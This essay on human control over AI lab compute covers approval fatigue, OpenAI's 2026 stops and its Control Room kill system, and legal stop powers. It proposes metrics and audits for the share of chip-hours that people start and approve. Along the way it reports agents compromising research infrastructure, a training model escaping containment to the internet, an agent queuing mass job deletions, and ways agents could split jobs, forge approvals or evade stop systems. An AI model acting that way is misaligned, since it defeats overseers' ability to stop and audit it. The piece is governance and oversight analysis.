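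The results for coding agents apply more directly to small experiments within a quota, which agents can submit by the hundred. A request may not show how much compute the reviewer is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script, which on a cluster could include a very large job.

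Routine approvals can also affect a large training run after executives have authorized it. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If an engineer had been reviewing them instead, after dozens of other requests that day, one careless approval could have ended runs that senior people had spent weeks debating.

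## What pauses and stop orders show about control

People can also control a workload after it has started, by stopping it. OpenAI stopped or restricted large parts of its own research several times between July and October 2026. Because the changes were abrupt, outsiders can treat these episodes as natural experiments and compare what happened before and after. The episodes give evidence on who could stop a workload and how long it took, and the August one also gives some evidence on what happened to the freed chips.

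### OpenAI's stops from July to October 2026

OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training on July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Containers are closed-off spaces where a model can run code. Some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success, relied on this service. OpenAI reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the restored service, which had tighter restrictions.

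The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some research on the newest models continued. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra, an upcoming model, were running tests of the new safety and security measures.

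On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached "Critical," the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk policy. OpenAI then required all work on Astra to run in more secure environments. On August 18, many jobs were still waiting to move, with safety and alignment work given priority. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

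OpenAI had promised a stricter response. According to Fortune (2026), its policy is to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Some Astra training continued in August, which may be consistent with the policy because the evidence was preliminary and OpenAI had written new security requirements. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the Critical level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

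On September 20, a research model in training reached the public internet despite restrictions meant to prevent this. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wider pause became public around September 25. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the episode from September 20 to October 1. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

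### How long a stop can take

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert about the problem in OpenAI's September run within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for likely breaches of its most important security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. If the September alert came under this rule, the run continued about two hours too long.

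Staff had the right to stop the run throughout, which Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority, but they took nearly three hours to turn it into real authority. An agent can do a great deal in that time, so a company's power to stop its workloads depends partly on how fast its staff can act.

### Where the chips went in August

In the week after the August 7 restrictions, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI gave no chip counts, but these percentages are enough to work out the proportions. If *A* is the initial allocation to Astra-class models and *B* is the initial allocation to all the others, then

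0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra-class models started with about a quarter of the total. The table shows what this means for every 1,000 chips in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed.

| Model class | Chips before | Chips a week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Others | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI rounded the 85 percent figure, but the drop would still be roughly 3 percent if the true value were 80 percent, and roughly 1.5 percent if it were 90 percent.

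One reading is that OpenAI's leaders have little control over how much compute the company uses. They restricted one model, and the chips went to other models without anyone needing to approve the move. OpenAI's description partly supports this reading. The company says compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses," and mentions researchers finding other work for the chips.

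But the leaders may have wanted the chips to stay busy. The restrictions were meant to make work on Astra more secure, and OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to lower total use. Take-or-pay contracts also give a company little reason to leave chips idle. By that standard the restrictions worked fairly well, since they removed 151 of every 255 chips from the model that worried OpenAI.

The August figures fit both readings, so they don't settle the question. July is more informative, because compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply when OpenAI shut down the container service. People at the company could evidently cut a large category of use by closing a service that much of it depended on. However, the chips may still have been used for other work, such as answering customers' requests.

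Quotas could plausibly explain what happened in August without a loss of control or a decision at the top. Suppose the imaginary lab's executives ban a model that occupies 200 of the 800 chips reserved for experiments. The researchers still have a quota of 800, so they use the freed chips for other experiments. To lower total use, the executives would also have to cut the quota to 600. A much better test of their control over total compute would be whether they could make that cut and keep the 200 chips idle while other teams asked for them.

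Substitution may also not explain all of the 17.2 percent increase. The comparison starts less than three weeks after the July shutdown, when some teams may still have been restarting their jobs, so their use might have risen that week even without the new restrictions on Astra. Some of the fall in Astra's allocation could have come from safety tests that finished on schedule. OpenAI says only that the pattern is "consistent with substitution."

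The figures cover a single week of reinforcement learning. They also count the chips allocated to each class of model, some of which may have been idle. The same figures for the September pause, which covered far more kinds of work, would make it easier to tell whether OpenAI can stop its most capable models without moving the chips to the next most capable ones.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of existing data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. The chips will probably be used for other work in the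 meantime, because Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts require it to pay for them whether or not it uses them.

### OpenAI's central stop system

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to stop individual jobs. The system, also called Control Room, tracks every research workload that uses inference and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it.

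凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can either raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

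If Control Room fails, is switched off or is tampered with, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This protection covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. It addresses the kind of problem that occurred in September, when the run continued after the automatic shutdown failed. But an outage could also halt a lot of legitimate work, which would give busy teams a reason to ask for exceptions.

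The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. In September, the alert alone took up to 15 minutes, so even an instant stop would have left the model several minutes to act. If staff then used their full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the 35 seconds would be about 1 percent of the total delay.

Control Room stops a model's output, but not every use of the chips. Reinforcement learning would soon stall because it needs a steady supply of that output. Pretraining learns from existing data, so refusing requests to the model wouldn't necessarily stop it. A program that an agent had already launched on other machines might also keep running. Once a job has stopped, the scheduler can give its chips to the next job in the queue, much as researchers found other uses for Astra's chips.

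To show that the system works, OpenAI would first have to show that it covers everything it should. Someone could compare Control Room's list of jobs with the scheduler's records and look for chips running a model that isn't on the list. A gap would be particularly serious if it let an agent start its own copy of a model outside the system.

OpenAI would also need to publish results from unannounced tests on real jobs, including the slowest stops. A handful of successes would prove little, because a system that fails 14 percent of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰). Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. Some tests should deliberately break Control Room to see whether output stops. Others should use agents instructed to get around it, because stopping a cooperative job is weak evidence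 that Control Room can stop one that resists.

Even then, readers would have to take OpenAI's word unless outsiders watched the tests. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that his company has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could choose the jobs for a test, time the stops and check the records.

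OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that companies should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The run would stop unless somebody made that case, so the safeguard wouldn't depend on catching problems quickly. But a written case can be wrong. In its case for the September run, OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

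### What governments can order

OpenAI ordered all of these stops itself. Apart from a landlord with a contractual right to suspend service, outsiders have few ways to stop a particular workload.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to have a policy for managing severe risks, like OpenAI's. Article 93 also allows the European Commission to request that a company take safety measures or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. These powers mainly concern models on the European market. They give the Commission considerable leverage over a company that wants European customers, but no clear power to halt a training run in the United States for a model not yet available in Europe.

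American law is weaker on this point. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework addresses, requires disclosure and incident reports but gives the state no general power to stop training. Federal law has no equivalent of the Commission's powers over AI models. In June, Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, reported in August that lawmakers were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. During OpenAI's September pause, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

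The companies' earlier proposals focused on model releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under OpenAI's plan, an outside evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic proposed tests like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft, and would have let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Neither plan's release rules would have stopped the September run, because that model was still in training.

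Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes letting the government block risky training. It also calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, contrasts the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A company could keep using its chips during the wait by running an older model for the same research, so the rule would limit what the newest model does more than how much compute the company uses.

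According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," which means an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic already follows some of the proposed practices and can afford inspections and paperwork that a small rival might struggle with. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the company with the strongest model would lose the most from it. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

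Other critics think the plan is too weak. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

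Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. The cap would apply to any model, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving chips from Astra to a run of the same size on another model. It could still split them among many smaller runs, which is one reason the agreement would also need to cover research. The two governments don't trust each other, so each would need a way to verify how the other country's chips were being used.

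## Indicators based on who starts and approves large workloads

A government that wanted to check how another country's companies use their chips would first have to decide what those companies should record. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee it. Three of the metrics bear directly on decisions about compute.

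### Existing proposals

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weaknesses | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | The part AI played in decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams | Answers are subjective and don't show whether the decision was good | High |
| Distribution of compute usage | Operations spent on each stage of training, testing, experiments, internal inference and serving customers | Companies may sort their work differently, and markets and efficiency gains also move the figures | High |
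| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and how much human approval each one needs | Written rules may differ from practice, and they ignore how reliable the AI is | Moderate to high |

The metric on high-stakes decisions is a survey, which a company could add to its existing sign-off process for training runs. Staff would record whether an AI system drew up the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they oversaw it.

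When the head of research at the imaginary lab approves an agent's plan for a training run, an ordinary record includes only that person's name. A survey form, if filled in honestly, would also show that the agent wrote the list of options and that nobody changed its recommendation. But staff may not answer honestly. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

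The metric on compute usage is weaker evidence of who decides. If internal inference grows faster than inference for customers, agents are probably doing more of the company's research. But a training run counts as training whether a person or an agent chose it.

Permission lists should be easy to compile, because a company that uses agents has to set their permissions anyway. They could also give early warning, because a lab would normally permit agents to launch large training runs before any agent did so. By contrast, Chan and colleagues admit that many of their metrics show only automation that has already happened. The weakness of permission lists is that managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without thinking.

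Companies would collect all three metrics. Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for the survey and the compute figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could design the survey questions and estimate compute usage from public sources, as Epoch AI already does.

None of this establishes what result would be worrying. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar figures, but that neither has proposed a level at which it would limit automation.

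### Weighting decisions by chip-hours

The survey doesn't weight decisions by compute, and the usage figures leave decisions out. The measure below combines decisions and compute. It is an illustration, and no company or regulator uses it.

Take every workload above some minimum size, and let *cᵢ* be the chip-hours that workload *i* used. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if a person started the workload and 0 otherwise. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if a person approved it and had the power to refuse, and 0 otherwise. Then

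human initiation share = Σ(*sᵢ* × *cᵢ*) ÷ Σ*cᵢ*

human approval share = Σ(*aᵢ* × *cᵢ*) ÷ Σ*cᵢ*

If the lab has several kinds of chip, it should first convert the counts to H100 equivalents (H100e). Starting a workload here means choosing its purpose and rough size. A researcher who tells an agent exactly which job to run has started that job, even though the agent typed the command.

The imaginary lab has 3,500 chips, which supply about 1,000,000 chip-hours in 12 days. Suppose it used them as follows.

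| Workloads | Chip-hours | Did a person start them? | Did a person approve each job? | Did a person approve the job or its budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started and approved by people | 600,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Started by agents within a budget that a person approved | 300,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Started by agents and approved by software | 100,000 | No | No | No |
| Human share | | 60% | 60% | 90% |

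People owned all the chips throughout. They started 60 percent of the work, measured in chip-hours, and approved either 60 or 90 percent of it, depending on whether a budget counts as approval.

A budget limits the agents but doesn't choose their experiments, so there is a case for counting work done under an approved budget as approved by people, and a case for not counting it. Publishing only the higher figure, which includes this work, could hide a large shift from people to agents. If agents took over half of the work that people now start, under a budget twice as large, the share started by people would fall to 30 percent and the share approved job by job would fall with it, but the share approved including budgets would stay at 90 percent.

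The higher figure is still useful because the lower one can miss a change in who approves budgets. If software began renewing the agents' budget automatically, the share approved job by job would stay at 60 percent, while the share that also counts budget approvals would fall from 90 to 60 percent. The higher figure would fall only if old approvals expire, so a lab could, for example, stop counting a budget as human-approved after three months unless someone reviews it again.

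The shares of workloads that people initiate and approve can also diverge. Suppose agents begin proposing a third of the jobs that people used to propose, and people still review each one. The share people initiate falls from 60 to 40 percent, while the share they approve stays at 60 percent. This is probably the first change to expect at a lab where agents write the experiments and managers still approve them.

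A low human share isn't necessarily bad if the agents are faithful, as Davidson argues. Chan and colleagues suggest reading their metrics together, and see cause for concern if AI takes a larger part in important decisions while the defects in its work also increase. The same applies to these shares, so it is more alarming for humans to start a smaller share of workloads if agents' experiments are also turning out badly.

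### How many people decide

Both shares would be the same whether one person approved everything or a hundred people did. A concentration measure can tell these cases apart. Let *pⱼ* be person *j*'s share of all the chip-hours that people approved. Then

concentration = Σ*pⱼ*²

Suppose one executive approved the 600,000 chip-hours in the example and another approved the budget for the agents' 300,000. Their shares are two-thirds and one-third, so concentration, the sum of the squared shares, is 4/9 + 1/9, or about 0.56. Dividing 1 by this number gives 1.8, so power is about as concentrated as if 1.8 people had equal shares. Concentration would be 0.10 for ten people with equal shares and 1 for a single approver. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

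The shares must be fractions of the 900,000 chip-hours that people approved, not the full million. Dividing by the million would give 0.45, and that number would fall as software approved more. A lab where people were losing control altogether would then appear to be distributing power more widely.

The next table applies the measures to a founder who takes over every approval and to a lab that hands work to agents.

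| Who decides | Human ownership | Human initiation | Human approval, job by job | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start all jobs, and ten managers approve equal amounts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Staff start all jobs, and the founder approves them all | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Agents start all jobs, software approves half, and the ten managers split the rest | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.10 |

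Ownership is the same in every row. Only concentration reveals the founder's takeover, and only the initiation and approval shares reveal the agents'.

Approval records may still be misleading about who controls a decision. An analyst might credit each member of a five-person committee with a fifth of the decision, even though four of them always vote with the chief executive. A manager who would be fired for refusing the founder's favorite project isn't an independent approver either. Concentration of control calculated from approval records is therefore best treated as a minimum.

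### Small jobs, long chains and standing services

A size threshold spares staff from filling in a form for every small test, but researchers or agents can evade it by splitting up large workloads. With a threshold of 10,000 chip-hours, they could submit a 50,000 chip-hour study as ten jobs of 5,000. Those jobs would then drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, which would overstate people's role. If the 100,000 chip-hours that software approved were excluded this way, human initiation would rise from 60 to 67 percent, and human approval, counting budget approvals, would reach 100 percent.

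A size threshold can overstate the share of compute used by workloads that people start, even if nobody cheats. When agents ran 1,500 small experiments alongside one training run that people had started, people accounted for 71 percent of the chip-hours. Each experiment used only 768 chip-hours, so the threshold would exclude them all and raise people's share to 100 percent.

As a precaution, the lab could add together all jobs that share a project, budget or parent agent before applying the threshold. It could also publish the fraction of its total chip-hours that the measure covers, so readers would notice if a lot of work fell below the threshold. American export officials have used the first approach for hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect in November adds up capacity across "linked data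 centers," so a company can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites.

Initiation is harder to attribute when agents launch other agents. Say a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method. The agent starts ten more agents, and each of those runs ten jobs of 3,000 chip-hours, so one instruction leads to 300,000 chip-hours of use. If the lab credits jobs to the first human instruction, human initiation in the worked example rises from 60 to 90 percent. If the lab traced every job back this way, the measure would be as useless as the human-owned share of compute, because almost every job has a person somewhere in its history. Crediting jobs to whatever submitted the command would understate human initiation, because a researcher who specified every detail would get no credit if an agent submitted the command.

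Crediting whoever last chose the job's purpose and size seems the most sensible compromise. To apply it, the lab would have to record which agent or job launched each new job and keep the instructions passed along the chain. Chan and colleagues mention related work in software development, where the coding-tool company Cursor has proposed a standard for labeling the parts of a program that AI wrote.

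The measure hardly fits inference. If 700 chips serve a model for 30 days and handle 100 million requests, they use 504,000 chip-hours, or about 18 chip-seconds per request, which is below any reasonable threshold. Counting the requests anyway would require determining whether each customer was a person or a program. A lab could instead treat the whole service as one workload and attribute it to whoever decided to launch it and set its size, but then a single decision might cover half the company's compute.

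It is probably better to report inference separately and to distinguish customers' use from the lab's own, as Chan and colleagues do for compute usage. For internal inference, the lab could record who decided how many agents to run. That decision is easy to miss because it may happen gradually, as each team adds a few more agents.

### Approvals and agendas

If a regulator required people to approve 80 percent of chip-hours job by job, the lab in the example could raise its share from 60 to 90 percent in an afternoon by having someone click "approve" on all the agents' jobs within the budget. It would still run the same experiments. An approval share therefore means little without evidence that the approvers would refuse a bad job, such as whether they rejected bad proposals planted to test them.

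Another of Chan and colleagues' metrics is an easier check. Companies would take a random sample of AI-generated work, record how closely people had reviewed each piece, and later count the defects. If reviewed experiments had as many serious mistakes after approval as unreviewed ones, the reviews might be accomplishing very little. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a sensible lab sends its riskiest work for review, but it would be more convincing among jobs of similar size and difficulty.

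Even careful approvers can choose only from the options that reach them. Bachrach and Baratz raised this objection to studies of open decisions. The survey question about who drew up the options can capture part of this problem. Suppose agents wrote the shortlist for 500,000 of the 600,000 chip-hours that people started and approved. The lab could still report that people initiated 60 percent of its chip-hours, because they picked the winning projects and set their size. But people would have both drawn up the options and picked the winning projects for only 100,000 chip-hours, or 10 percent of the total.

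That 10 percent might be too low. A head of research who rejects two shortlists and asks for a third has shaped the options without writing any of them. The figure also leaves out projects that people gave up on before applying. Interviews could cover both, but the answers would be hard to convert into chip-hours.

### What European law requires companies to report

The best source for these figures would be a company's own job logs, with added fields for who started each job, who approved it, under which budget, and which job or agent launched it. These logs are private, and most lack some of these fields. Governments can require reports, though, so it matters what their rules already cover.

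The European Union comes closest to having a public register of large training runs. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, according to the law firm Steptoe. The developer must then tell the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

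The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text of the law as of July 2026, allows a developer two weeks to give notice after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the reason for such early notice. Training takes a lot of planning, including reserving compute in advance, so a developer can know how much compute a run will use before it ends. Somebody must therefore have approved a large amount of compute by the time the notice is due. But Article 52 requires only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, not who proposed or approved the run.

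The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is also very high for this purpose. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so a training run that achieves 40 percent of that would take about 7 million chip-hours to reach the threshold. The imaginary lab's two-month run on 2,000 chips would use 2.88 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The lab wouldn't have to notify anyone about the run, even though starting it is the largest decision anyone there makes.

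Experiments are even harder to track. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the act covers only models on the European market and excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach it. A lab might therefore let agents run enormous experiments on an internal model without having to report them. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it also has to protect trade secrets, so it might not publish even an expanded notice in full.

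### American rules for cloud companies

The United States has approached the question through cloud companies instead of developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended requiring these companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with hacking.

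The proposed customer file would include names, addresses, means of payment and the customer's "beneficial owners," meaning people who hold at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The training reports would add the expected amount of compute, the planned start and end dates and information about the model, according to Lawfare.

These items identify who owns or controls the customer, but not who decided on the run. The researcher who designed it and the vice president who approved it would both be missing unless they controlled the company. The closest thing to a record of who started the run is the required log of the internet addresses from which customers use or manage their accounts, with dates and times, but an agent and a researcher at the same company could easily share an address.

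President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* recounts. The rule was still a proposal that March, and no final version is publicly known.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the rule had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who care about the privacy of personal and commercial information. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at CSET, supported the identity checks but wanted the government to delay the training reports until allies adopted similar rules. This was reasonable, since customers who disliked the reports could otherwise have rented chips from a foreign provider.

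Later American measures have mostly concerned China's access to compute. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets certain chips go to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

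The November export rule is binding. American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet didn't count as exporting it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Companies now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

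The rule depends on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered and on how much capacity the customer can use. Morrison Foerster describes no condition about who starts or approves the customer's jobs. A Chinese company would need the same license whether its founders approve every job or agents control its whole cluster.

Federal measures for developers don't fill the gap. According to The Washington Times (2026), Trump signed an order in June that gives the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, but only if developers agree, and the order rules out treating the arrangement as a licensing requirement. The government might learn from such access what a finished model can do, but not how the developer decided to train it.

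Cloud companies could supply part of the missing data. They already hold technical information that can help distinguish training from inference and show how much compute a customer has used, without anyone reading the customer's files. This would give the denominator for rented chips, but the numerator would still have to come from the customer, because approvals take place in the customer's own meetings and software.

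### Confidentiality and verification

Companies have good reasons to keep the underlying records private, since competitors could learn from a list of large jobs when the next model is coming and which research looks promising. The human shares would reveal much less, because a lab can publish "60 percent" without saying whether it used a million chip-hours or a billion. A sudden jump in a weekly figure might still show that a big training run had begun, so quarterly figures would be safer.

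Industry-wide averages keep each company's figure confidential only if enough companies take part. If two companies of equal size average 70 percent, the one at 60 percent can work out that the other is at 80 percent. With five companies, each can work out only the average of the other four.

Verifying the figures is harder. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and recommend having outside organizations check the results or collect the data with standard methods. An auditor with access to the logs could begin by comparing the logged total with the chip-hours available. The imaginary lab's chips supply 1,008,000 chip-hours in 12 days, so a log totaling 1,000,000 leaves only 8,000 to explain, which idle chips could easily account for. If the log totaled only 800,000, the auditor would want to know what the chips were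 doing for the other 208,000.

Outsiders can check the total in a workload log against independent estimates of chip ownership and use, but these estimates are too rough to reveal small omissions. The top of Epoch AI's range for DeepMind is about 2.5 times the bottom, so a log that omitted half of the lab's work might still look plausible. Electricity records and cloud bills would be much more precise.

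The auditor could then check a random sample. Sampling chip-hours instead of jobs makes sense because it concentrates the effort on large workloads. A run that used 300,000 of the million chip-hours would come up about 30 times in 100 draws, and would take only one investigation. The margin of error is roughly

2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the human share and *n* is the number of draws. For a share of 60 percent, 100 draws give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 draws give about 5. That is good enough to notice agents taking over a large part of the work, though not a gradual change of two or three points a year.

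For each sampled workload, the auditor would look for messages or documents from before the launch that show who chose it. The time stamps matter because a lab could fill in names afterward. Control of the log also matters because agents like those that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure might be able to enter a person's name in the approval field. The records would be more trustworthy if the job software wrote them automatically to a system that neither agents nor the managers under review could edit.

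Logs can't easily show that an approver had the power to refuse. The auditor would have to look for large proposals that somebody rejected or reduced, find out whether the decision remained in effect, and ask the approvers in private what would have happened if they had said no.
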